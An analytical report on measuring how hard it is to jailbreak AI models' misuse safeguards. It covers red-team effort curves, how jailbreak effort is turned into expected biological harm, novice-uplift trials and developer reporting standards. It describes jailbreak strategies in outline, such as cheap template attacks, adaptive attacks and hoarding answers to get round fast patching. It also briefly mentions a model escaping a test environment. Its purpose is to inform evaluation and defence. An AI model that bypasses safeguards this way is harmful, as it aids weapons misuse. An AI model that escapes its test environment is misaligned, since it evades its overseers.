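A larger Qwen2.5 model costs 20 times as much to break as a smaller one with the expensive attack, but less than three times as much with the cheap one. Attackers will use the cheap one, so it would be misleading for a developer to quote only the twentyfold increase, and any cost figure means little unless it covers the cheapest attack that works.

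Averages over subjects can mislead in the same way. On the Qwen3-4B model with extra safety training, the computation that template attacks needed to succeed on half of the requests varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, with harassment among those needing the most and cybercrime among those needing the least. The extra training even made the model easier to exploit for cybercrime and for chemical and biological weapons, as measured by the average risk gained per unit of computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that safety training data covers some subjects much more thoroughly than others.

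The curves also show that more effort sometimes stops helping. When the researchers optimised prompts on a very small open model and tried them on a larger one, the success rate rose quickly and then levelled off at 15%. The rule of three assumes a constant rate, under which an attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds, but with an attack like this one they could keep trying indefinitely without success unless they switched to another method.

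Computation is a poor measure of how hard it is to attack a hosted model, however. The compute-heavy attack took three to ten hours on a single graphics processor to cover 200 requests, or one to three minutes each. A twentyfold difference in so little computation won't deter anybody. The main obstacles to attacking Claude or ChatGPT are more likely to be the skilled time and replacement accounts required, and the risk of getting caught. The models in this study had none of the filters that protect hosted ones, and Ehghaghi and colleagues did not use attacks designed around a particular defence. Developers could usefully copy the study's curve by plotting attack success against hours, dollars or accounts, which would be much more informative than a single total.

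### Whether a result carries over to another product

A test covers only the configuration the testers attacked. Anthropic's final classifier system includes a probe that reads the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so engineers can't simply move the probe to another model. Even an identical classifier can fail in another product if engineers connect it wrongly. Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs can act as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the whole system in each environment where it will run.

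Settings that look minor can also affect the result. Timm and colleagues write that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer before answering. They ran most models at high reasoning levels and call this a conservative choice. That is fair for the models that failed, since they would probably have done worse at lower levels. But a model that passed at high levels might still fail at lower ones, so somebody who uses GPT-5.6 Sol at a low reasoning level can't rely on its results at medium and high levels. All the tests also used plain chat requests through the API, so they provide little evidence about products in which the model uses tools over many steps.

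*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models and deployments. Until there is one, it seems safest to treat each configuration as untested unless the developer can show that its safeguards are the same as those in a tested configuration and work the same way.

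### Whether it carries over to the next version

A new model's safeguards may improve in one domain but weaken in another, although developers often describe them as the same as the last model's or better. Grok 4.5 resisted the expert-made biology attacks that had broken Grok 4.3, but in the other four domains, expert-made attacks produced about as many universal jailbreaks as before, or more. The biology result didn't predict the direction of change in chemistry.

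The Tulu3 models in the table above show that later training can undo earlier gains. After training on examples, the model answered half of the requests within ten tries of the template attack. Two further stages of training raised that to 90%, although nobody had attacked the model or removed a safeguard in between.

Hosted systems can also change without a new model. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tracks which biology requests AI models refuse. Its paper *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that scores change from one day to the next, which SecureBio takes as evidence that developers keep adjusting their safeguards. A score therefore needs a date, and after a few months it mostly describes how the system used to behave.

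After a developer fixes a jailbreak, only later testing measures the robustness of the repaired system. Suppose testers find a universal jailbreak after 300 hours, the developer fixes it, and the testers spend another 200 hours without finding a second. Reporting 500 hours with no known universal jailbreak outstanding would be misleading, because only the last 200 hours count, and they give a lower bound of about 67 hours on the mean time to find one. The earlier find also suggests that there may be others. OpenAI fixed jailbreaks between rounds of testing on GPT-5.6, and the UK institute found new ones in every round. After a history like that, a round with no finds would have to be long to outweigh the earlier rounds.

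The quality of jailbroken answers can also change between versions. Anthropic's 2025 tests gave some evidence that jailbreaks made answers worse. Timm and colleagues cite more recent research in which this effect disappears as models become more capable, and conclude that developers can't rely on it.

### Whether it carries over to new attacks

The bound for zero finds covers only the kinds of attack the testers used, and no statistical method can extend it to kinds nobody tried. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, who attacked 12 recently published defences with methods adapted to each one. They got past the defences more than 90% of the time, though the original papers had reported failure rates near zero.

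Defences can become weaker against one kind of attack as they improve against another. Extra safety training made Qwen3-4B slightly harder to break with templates, but the share of requests it answered under the optimised attack rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this increase to the training, which used attacks written in natural language that looked nothing like the optimised prompts.

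Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, even though these can work especially well against the most robust models. Results based on fixed attacks are therefore least informative about what a capable attacker could do against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What a developer or tester has to report

Each inference needs its own information:

- To calculate how long a universal jailbreak takes to find, a reader needs the total hours, the method of counting them, the number of finds, and the definition of "universal" that the testers fixed beforehand.
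- To apply the bound to skilled attackers, a reader needs the hours that skilled testers spent, separately from everybody else's.
- To judge whether persistence pays off, a reader needs the number of hours each tester spent and how far into their work each find came.
- To turn a success rate per attempt into a chance over many attempts, a reader needs to know what counts as an attempt and how often repeating a failed one succeeds.
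- To judge from a low average whether a universal jailbreak is likely, a reader needs the success rate of the best single attack across all the requests.
- To interpret a figure in dollars, a reader needs to know whether it is money spent or a statistical bound, whether it includes labour, and what tools and inside information it assumes.
- To rely on a zero from an automated grader, a reader needs the share of successful attacks that the grader misses in that subject.
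- To apply the result to a product on sale today, a reader needs the exact configuration and version tested, the dates, and any changes to the safeguards since, including repairs during the test.
- To judge how much the result says about new attacks, a reader needs the broad classes of attack that the testers tried and the ones they left out.

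## How does the effort to bypass safeguards translate into risk?

Suppose a developer learns that a novice needs about 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak. The developer still doesn't know whether the model is safe to release, because 40 hours of extra work could deter almost all or almost none of the people who want to make a weapon. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the missing step as choosing a measure of how well safeguards work and deciding what value is good enough for a given level of risk.

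The example safety case that Clymer and colleagues wrote with the institute in May 2025 is the fullest published attempt to translate bypass effort into risk. It converts hours of jailbreaking into expected harm per year, which a developer can compare with a limit.

### The claim and the effort curves

The developer begins with the claim it wants to defend, that the assistant with its safeguards adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm. Companies usually describe risk levels in words such as "High", so the developer has to replace the word with a number of deaths or dollars per year, which is hard. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that if a threshold refers to "meaningfully" helping an amateur, somebody has to decide how much help is meaningful and which weapons count.

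The developer supports the claim by arguing that the assistant can raise the risk only by helping novices along one path to a weapon, that the safeguards keep the harm from that path below the limit, and that the safeguards will stay in place. Most of the work goes into estimating the harm from that path.

Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the path, in the same proportions as a real attacker's requests. If a third of a novice's questions would be about failed experiments, a third of the set should be too. The people who build the safeguards don't see the requests, so they can't tune the filters to them.

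Each red-teamer's work then gives a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. The shape of the curve matters because the time to a first answer can be misleading. If one tester gets nothing for 30 hours, then finds a universal jailbreak and collects 20 answers in the next hour, while another uses narrow jailbreaks to get one answer every three hours, the second gets a first answer about ten times as fast. But after 31 hours, the first has 20 answers and the second has 10.

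The developer tests account bans separately and adds the hours of delay they cause to each curve. If testers find too few jailbreaks to show how well patching works, the developer can make variations of each one and give them to several testers. It then combines the curves and extends them to estimate how many hours an attacker would need to get any number of answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the make-up of a red team, its instructions and the number of attack rounds can change the results considerably.

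### From hours to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues estimate the harm in a year as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from each successful one. p(t) is the chance that someone who spends t hours succeeds, and f(t) describes how long people try before they stop. The integral is the average chance of success over everyone who tries.

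The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the guarded assistant. The difference is the harm the assistant adds. (For the world without the assistant, the paper prints the success curve of the unguarded assistant, apparently by mistake.)

Safeguards enter the calculation only as lost time:

p_guarded(t + E) = p_unguarded(t)

E is the time needed to evade the safeguards for all the requests a person would make in t hours of work. A person who never gives up has the same chance of eventually succeeding as they would without the safeguards, but takes longer. The safeguards reduce the expected harm because some people give up before they succeed.

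### A worked example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is made up. Fifty people a year start a project to make a weapon. The project takes 300 hours of work, spread over 30 days, with an unguarded model and 1,000 hours with only the internet. After every 200 hours of work, half of those still working have given up. Of those who finish, 0.2% succeed, and each success kills 1,000 people. Without the model, the expected toll is about 3 deaths a year. The developer's limit is 10 additional deaths a year.

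The project needs an answer to one question a day that the safeguards would block, so 30 answers in total. A jailbreak that works on all these questions takes 20 hours to find and works until the developer fixes it. The attacker then has to spend another 20 hours finding a new one.

| Developer fixes each jailbreak after | Jailbreaks needed | Total hours, including the search | Share of people who last that long | Added deaths per year |
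|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0 | 300 | 35% | 32 |
| 30 days | 1 | 320 | 33% | 30 |
| 10 days | 3 | 360 | 29% | 26 |
| 3 days | 10 | 500 | 18% | 15 |
| 1 day | 30 | 900 | 4% | 1 |

The jailbreak takes 20 hours to find in every row with safeguards. A red-team report that gave only that figure would look the same for a developer whose model adds 30 deaths a year as for one whose model adds 1.

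But fast repair helps much less if fixes block only the exact technique. If an attacker can then get a variation working in 2 hours instead of 20, one-day fixes leave 24 added deaths a year instead of 1. The UK institute's repeated success against GPT-5.6 suggests this could happen. The developer also has to learn about a jailbreak before fixing it.

An attacker could also get around fast fixes by saving up answers. An attacker who could list all 30 questions on the first day would need only one jailbreak, and the added deaths would stay at 30 however fast the fixes came. Clymer and colleagues assume that novices can use only a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more. This seems fair for questions that a novice can't ask until an experiment fails, but less so for general instructions.

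### Watching for new jailbreaks after release

The red team keeps attacking the model after its release, and its results change the effort curves, which in turn changes the estimate of harm. The developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets when their price falls to what a novice might pay.

To check whether their one-month deadline for repairs is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a release in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Novices start their projects at random times, and those partway through speed up once the jailbreak appears. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the limit because the projects take months. A developer that restricted access after one month would therefore have kept the risk below the limit.

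The three-month figure depends on the settings the researchers chose. They also assumed that the jailbreak wouldn't change how many people try, which is doubtful because a widely publicised jailbreak could attract people who otherwise wouldn't have tried.

### How many people try, and how many give up

Nobody has good data on the number of attempts, because a developer sees only the suspicious users it detects. Clymer and colleagues would ask experts to estimate it. Expected harm rises in proportion to the number of attempts. If 500 people a year made attempts in the invented example, instead of 50, even one-day fixes would leave 13 added deaths, which is above the limit.

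Experts also have to estimate how long people keep trying before they give up. Red-team tests can't measure this because testers stop when the pay no longer seems worth it, and somebody who wants to kill large numbers of people may stop for quite different reasons. If half of the remaining people in the example gave up every 400 hours instead of every 200, the harm added under one-day fixes would rise from 1.3 deaths a year to 3.3.

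Some of the simplifications probably exaggerate the risk. The calculation treats time as the only obstacle, so it leaves out the people whom safeguards deter from starting because they fear being reported. But it also assumes that each success does the same damage with and without the assistant. That may be reasonable for a model that helps novices copy a known weapon, but it would understate the danger of a model that helps someone design a worse one, which is what the upper capability thresholds address.

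The restriction to novices is harder to defend. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help to experts matters more for the worst outcomes and will come before help to novices. In the worked example, a trained biologist might need 5 blocked answers where a novice needs 30. If the developer fixes each jailbreak in one day, the biologist would spend 100 hours on jailbreaking and the novice 600.

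### How much a successful bypass helps

How easily an attacker can bypass the safeguards matters little if the AI model is not much use to them. Suppose the unguarded model in the example cut the project from 1,000 hours to 800 instead of 300. Even without safeguards, it would then add about 3 deaths a year. With one-day fixes, an attacker would take longer using jailbreaks than working without the model.

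The best evidence on this input comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were assigned to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial roughly measures how much a very good jailbreak would have helped novices in the summer of 2025.

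Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), though that difference was not statistically significant either. More of its members also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

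After seeing how few people finished, the researchers pooled the data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. In the worked example, the unguarded model multiplies the expected deaths by about 11. If the multiplier were 1.32 instead, the unguarded model would add 1 death a year. At 2.35, the top of the interval, it would add 4.

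A developer shouldn't use the trial that way, though, because Hong and colleagues warn that it may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. They supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, and their participants had only four hours of training in using AI.

People also disagree about why the models helped so little. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the view that an untrained person often lacks skill more than knowledge. Both groups in the 2025 trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which is consistent with this view. If hands-on skill is the obstacle, improving written advice will have a limited effect.

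Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks with a colleague and found a different obstacle. One task involved choosing the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many had requested several and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 ended up with pieces and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

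The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. This is a good reason to expect a larger effect today. But the 29 participants may have been more able than the others, who might not have succeeded 41% of the time even with better advice.

Computer-based studies give higher estimates of how much AI helps than laboratory studies do. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by one of the people behind the trial, notes that OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In Scale AI's *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices using AI models scored 28% on the same virology test, above the experts' 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored 55% to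 61% without a human. The novices apparently used only part of the models' ability, although the latest models may be better than the ones they had. The study had only ten people without a science background for its written and multiple-choice tests.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate forecasts what such a repeat would find. Before the 2025 results came out, the median forecast for the AI group was 27%, but the actual figure was 5.2%. Afterwards, the median forecast for a 2026 repeat was 7%. That may be too low if bad advice from the models was a large part of why the AI group's 2025 result was so low.

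In the survey, Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when forecasters imagined a laboratory trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. The forecast risk only roughly doubled despite the fivefold difference in laboratory success, perhaps partly because "human-caused" includes laboratory accidents, most of which don't involve novices with chatbots.

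If every such outbreak killed exactly 100,000 people, an increase of 0.4 percentage points would mean 400 expected deaths a year. But the forecasters disagreed widely about the initial risk. In the first survey, a quarter of them put it at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. Their estimates converged after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, but that doesn't show the estimates became more accurate.

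### Should release decisions use these numbers?

Google DeepMind acknowledges in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that relating the difficulty of bypassing safeguards to overall risk needs more research. Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs. They also warn that a developer who handled this uncertainty by making every assumption pessimistic would raise false alarms and restrict useful products unnecessarily.

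A developer that wants to release a model could also choose inputs that favor release. Experts can honestly disagree by a factor of ten about the number of attempts, which is enough to change whether the same safeguards meet a limit. When the result is a single number, readers may pay less attention to how much of it came from a survey.

Calculating the risk can still be useful because developers already make these judgements, mostly without writing them down. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic forecast how often a highly effective public jailbreak would be available, but did not say how much harm would result. With a formula, critics can see which input they disagree with and change it. They can also compare safeguards with measures outside AI, such as DNA screening, which lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds without making a jailbreak harder to find.

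The calculation is probably more useful for choosing between safeguards than for deciding whether a model's risk falls below a limit. In the worked example, moving from 30-day to one-day fixes reduces the added harm by more than 90%, whether 50 or 500 people try and whether half of those remaining give up every 200 hours or every 400. But whether the result is under 10 deaths a year depends on which of those guesses the developer picks. A developer could reasonably spend money on faster fixes because of such an estimate, but would have much weaker grounds for releasing a model because the estimate was 9 deaths instead of 11.

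## What do published reports include, and what do they leave out?

Outsiders can check a developer's claims about its safeguards only if the developer publishes enough about the tests behind them. Two proposed standards describe what developers should publish. GovAI's 2026 report covers biological safeguards, and STREAM, from August 2025, covers tests of what a model knows about chemistry and biology. Even detailed reports leave out much of the information listed in these standards, including items that a competitor has published.

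### What GovAI wants developers to report

GovAI makes seven recommendations, which ask developers to:

1. Test safeguards on shared benchmarks, and report results for each category of biological risk along with the false-positive rate on harmless prompts.
2. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how well the model performs once they have.
3. Judge the safeguards separately for each major deployment configuration.
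4. Specify how the requirements rise as a model gives more uplift (extra help towards a harmful project), even within one capability tier.
5. Report how they reassess and update the safeguards after new findings.
6. Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable.
7. Add other oversight wherever vetted researchers get looser restrictions.

SecureBio's BioTIER is a candidate for the shared benchmark, since it already tracks which biology requests different models refuse. But a developer can tune its filters to any benchmark it knows about, and testing with plain requests reveals little about how the filters handle disguised ones. Developers would therefore also have to report how easily people can bypass the filters.

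GovAI also asks how well the model performs after a bypass, because jailbreaks differ greatly in how much they reduce the quality of the model's answers. One attack on Claude Opus 4 more than halved the model's score on science questions, while OpenAI's best automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6 barely affected that model's hacking ability. If both developers reported only that a jailbreak existed, the two results would look equally serious.

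GovAI's recommendation about capability tiers addresses a gap in the current ratings. Anthropic rated both Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 as CB-1, although it was uncertain whether Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2. If the tier alone sets the requirements, a model just short of CB-2 needs no better protection than one that has just reached CB-1. Anthropic seems to go beyond this in practice, because it blocks biology questions on Fable that it lets Opus 5 answer. GovAI recommends that developers state such a rule so that outsiders can check whether they follow it.

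Reassessment matters because safeguards can change soon after a developer describes them. Constantin reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, only about two months after the model's June launch. Descriptions of the filters from the launch were then out of date. A useful update would include which requests the new filters let through and whether red-teamers had attacked those filters.

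Anthropic describes its vetted-access programmes for life scientists and cybersecurity organisations as "recently expanded", so more people can presumably now use the model with looser filters. If the company followed GovAI's recommendations, it would pair this with other oversight, perhaps closer review of these users' logs.

GovAI doesn't consider its list complete. Most current evaluations look at safeguards on the model itself, so they miss account checks and monitoring after release. The report outlines questions for assessing all these safeguards and sketches how to combine the answers into "safeguard levels" that would show which kinds of attacker a deployment could withstand. The report hasn't gone through formal peer review.

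A single level would be convenient for whoever approves a release, but it could hide a serious weakness. Suppose a product scores 9 out of 10 for its filters, 9 for monitoring and 0 for identity checks. The average is 6, even though a banned user can return within minutes under another name. Using the lowest score instead would give the product a 0, which ignores its strong filters and monitoring. Developers would need to publish the separate scores alongside the level.

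### What STREAM covers

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a reader needs to know about a benchmark, here meaning a fixed set of questions that tests a model's knowledge or skill. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Their questions fall into six groups:

- **Threat:** Which danger does the test address, what result would rule it in or out, and what does a sample question look like?
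- **Construction and grading:** How many questions are there, who or what grades the answers, and how far do graders agree?
- **Elicitation:** Which version did the developer test, with which safeguards switched on, and how did it try to get the best performance out of the model?
- **Performance:** What were the scores, how uncertain are they, and how do they change under other conditions?
- **Baseline:** How did human experts do, or what other comparison is there?
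- **Interpretation:** What did the developer conclude, what evidence would have changed its mind, how long did it have to study the results before release, and did anybody disagree?

Whether safeguards were active during testing affects the case for releasing a model. Testing only with safeguards on can make the model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. Readers need to know what the model can do without safeguards before they can judge how strong the safeguards have to be.

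STREAM assesses how well a test is reported, so a developer could get full marks for a clear account of a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues justify the standard partly by pointing to Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and to Merck, which obscured data on the heart risks of its drug Vioxx. These cases show why outsiders want to see the evidence, but STREAM is better suited to honest developers who leave things out. A checklist would probably not have stopped Volkswagen, because a company willing to falsify test results could also falsify its report.

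If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent third party and include that party's statement in the report. STREAM's criteria don't cover red-teaming or studies of how much a model helps people, although an appendix gives preliminary guidance on such studies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on reporting tiers counts both red-teaming and such studies as biological safety evaluations, alongside benchmarks.

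### How three reports compared with STREAM

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had helped write the STREAM standard, applied it to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed of their time and came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed. The results therefore show how far good reporting practice had developed without the standard, not how companies respond to one.

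For most tests, two of the researchers independently marked each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied, and all three then discussed the marks. They marked a criterion as partly satisfied if the report met STREAM's minimum requirements for it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, only one researcher made the initial assessment because time was short.

STREAM has 28 criteria, or 23 if each set of alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, counts as one. For 16 of the 23, at least one of the three reports met the criterion fully or partly, and for eight of those, at least one met it fully. Individual reports did much worse. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 criteria on any one test, even counting partial marks, and Google DeepMind's met at most 5 of the 19 that applied. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another.

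For example, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Only Google DeepMind published confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic published scores from human experts. Each company could have improved its report by including both.

The omissions sometimes changed what a reader would conclude. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI used an easier version, in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio later ran its recommended version, in which the model has to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI named the version it used but didn't explain what difference that might make, although it explained its changes to another test very clearly.

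Google DeepMind's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that Gemini was improving but not how it compared with human experts. Reed and colleagues added expert scores and found that the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model.

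Anthropic reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons but did not publish a sample question. Readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project, which would imply quite different risks. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example with the sensitive parts blacked out, as OpenAI did in earlier work.

Every report failed to satisfy the same seven criteria. The most important is probably that the developer state what evidence would have changed its conclusion. OpenAI had set indicative thresholds internally, and Anthropic published a threshold for each test, but readers couldn't see what combination of results would have led to a higher risk rating.

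That gap seems to have lasted longer than the others. Reed and colleagues thought reports were becoming more detailed, and the Mythos 5.2 card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, fits that impression. Anthropic reports that 13 of 16 people in one biology exercise said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. It also reports that the exercise had technical problems and that the model was poor at judging which ideas were new. But these details don't resolve Mowshowitz's complaint that the CB-2 threshold is unstated.

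Reed and colleagues sent each company's safety team a summary of the marks and the reasons for them, and considered any objections before finalising the assessment. They acknowledge that other people could apply the same criteria and reach different marks.

### A checklist for red-team tests

Most of STREAM's questions also make sense for red-teaming, where a small omission can matter as much. For example, the total number of testing hours means little if the developer doesn't say how many of those hours were worked by experts and which version they attacked.

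The table uses twelve items drawn from STREAM, GovAI's recommendations and the calculations for red-team results. It applies them to two sets of disclosures: Anthropic's 2025 publications on its first classifiers, and OpenAI's account of the UK institute's tests of GPT-5.6. The OpenAI entry on false positives comes from OpenAI's later safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. "Present" means that a reader could use the information to interpret the result, and "partial" means that important details are missing.

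| Item | Anthropic, first classifiers | OpenAI, mainly on GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Number and skill of testers | Present: about 183 active participants, from newcomers to professionals | Partial: specialists at a named institute |
| Hours | Present: an estimated 4,720, with a range | Partial: jailbreaks often took hours |
| Access | Present: a description of the system and feedback on answers | Present: the rules, the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels |
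| Pay | Present: up to $15,000 per report, $95,000 in total | Not applicable: the UK government funds the institute's tests |
| Success criterion | Present: one technique, detailed answers to all ten questions | Absent: no threshold for "universal" |
| Jailbreaks found | Present: none universal, with the number of near misses | Partial: universal jailbreaks in every round, but no count |
| Severity | Present: answers scored against the safeguards-off model | Partial: hacking ability apparently intact, but no score |
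| Time to fix | Partial: timings from a trial of the repair method | Partial: fixes between rounds |
| Retest | Partial: old attacks replayed on the release version | Present: new attacks after earlier fixes |
| Version tested | Present: a prototype that Anthropic never sold | Partial: several versions before launch |
| Domains and configurations | Partial: weapons questions on one prototype | Partial: cyber misuse, with no biology results from the institute |
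| False positives | Present: about 44% of ordinary traffic refused | Partial: an improvement on GPT-6 Astra, without a rate |

The table leaves out Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, and most of what the two companies it covers have published since July 2026, so readers can't use it to rank developers or judge how complete the newest cards are.

Adding up the marks would also be misleading. Anthropic has more of them, but its fullest account is of a prototype that never became a product. OpenAI leaves out numbers needed to compare GPT-5.6 with other models, but it discloses that specialists broke the safeguards in every round and expect to do so again, which is more useful to someone deciding how much to trust the product. It also prints an outside tester's pessimistic forecast next to its own account of the repairs, as STREAM recommends when people disagree about results.

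The three 2025 reports also complemented each other. Anthropic published a scoring rule, hours and payments, while OpenAI published the inside access its testers had and their success against repaired safeguards. Each company would find it hard to claim that the details the other published are impossible to report.

### What companies say about the newest models

In the summary of its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls the model "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including across longer trajectories", meaning longer runs of actions. It cites internal and external testing, new automated attacks, and regression tests, which replay jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to see whether they still fail. Many announcements cover retesting less well. But OpenAI doesn't give the size of the improvement there, and "significantly" could mean that a jailbreak takes twice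 as long to find or a hundred times as long. GPT-5.6 is also a weak baseline, given how often the institute broke it.

OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse more dual-use requests from users it flags as potentially high-risk. This could make the safeguards more precise, but it complicates reporting. A red-teamer whose failed attempts get their account flagged would face a stricter model than an attacker on an unflagged account. A developer would have to say which kind of account its testers used and give separate false-positive rates for flagged and unflagged users.

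Readers would also benefit from separate results for each layer of safeguards. OpenAI's post on preparing Astra for release describes three layers against cyber misuse: model refusals, safety classifiers, and detection of abuse afterwards. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had mainly strengthened the classifiers, including some that read the model's internal activity. For Astra, it did more work on the model's own behaviour. If a customer's configuration lacks one of these layers, a result for the full system won't show how much protection remains.

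OpenAI claims a "Pareto improvement" for Astra, meaning that it handles unsafe requests better without refusing more harmless ones (false positives). Reporting both results together is sensible, but readers can't compare Astra with another company's model without the rates at which it handles unsafe requests correctly and refuses harmless ones.

Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.2 are more specific but still ambiguous. According to Help Net Security, the company recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity. But TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a guide to the month's releases, describes the 55% as a drop in blocks on legitimate requests, which is a different measure.

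Suppose the old filters blocked 1,000 requests, 900 legitimate and 100 harmful, and the new ones block 450. If those 450 include all 100 harmful requests, Anthropic has cut false positives by 61% and lost no protection. If they include none, it has cut false positives by 50% and let all 100 harmful requests through. Anthropic's claim that the safeguards are as robust as before would, if true, rule out the second case.

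The test also covered only Claude.ai and two other Anthropic products, Claude Code and Cowork. Customers who build on the API or reach Fable through a cloud provider may send quite different requests and see a different change.

Help Net Security reports that outside organisations, including the UK institute, METR and Frontier Design, tested the underlying model before release. The article mentions them in a passage about the model's own unsafe behaviour, such as escaping from a test environment, so it isn't evidence that they attacked Fable's misuse filters. A list of respected testers can make safeguards sound better tested than they are if the developer doesn't say what each tester examined.

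Any standard also has to suit the pace of releases. According to TecAdmin's list, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released seven models between 9 and 18 November 2026. Companies are unlikely to write a long new safeguards report for each one, which is a good reason to use a short form they can update. McCaslin and colleagues offer a three-page template for capability tests, and the twelve items above would take less space.

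### The Future of Life Institute's grades

Readers who want a quick comparison can turn to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it publishes the index about twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies from A+ to F in six areas, one of which is risk assessment:

| Company | Risk assessment grade |
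|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ |
| Meta | D+ |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | F |
| DeepSeek | F |
| Mistral | F |
| Z.ai | F |

OpenAI came first in this area despite sharing its letter grade with two others, because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a wider range of outside testers.

The grade covers six indicators. Three concern the company's own work: whether it tests for dangerous capabilities, how openly it describes its efforts to get the model's best performance in those tests, and whether it runs controlled trials of how much the model helps people do harm. The other three concern outsiders: whether independent experts review the evaluations, whether they get meaningful access to test the model before release, and whether the company pays people to report flaws in the model's behaviour.

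A company can therefore do well on the index without having strong safeguards. Google DeepMind got the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI, but FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for the other two companies' models. The results don't conflict, because the index grades how companies assess risk and FAR.AI attacked the finished product.

The Future of Life Institute grades the robustness of safeguards under another area, current harms, where Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI an F. But that grade also reflects privacy, watermarking and military use, among other things, so it doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks on its own either.

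Seven independent experts did the grading, though not all of them graded every area. They could weigh the indicators as they chose, and the institute averaged their grades without publishing individual ones. Readers therefore can't tell whether a C+ reflects mediocre work throughout or good testing with poor outside review. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't account for GPT-5.6 or anything released after it.

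The institute relies mostly on what companies publish, and acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell poor practice from poor disclosure. It also has to assume that official reports are truthful. It sent the companies 35 questions to fill some of the gaps. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, but xAI did not respond, for the first time since the index began.

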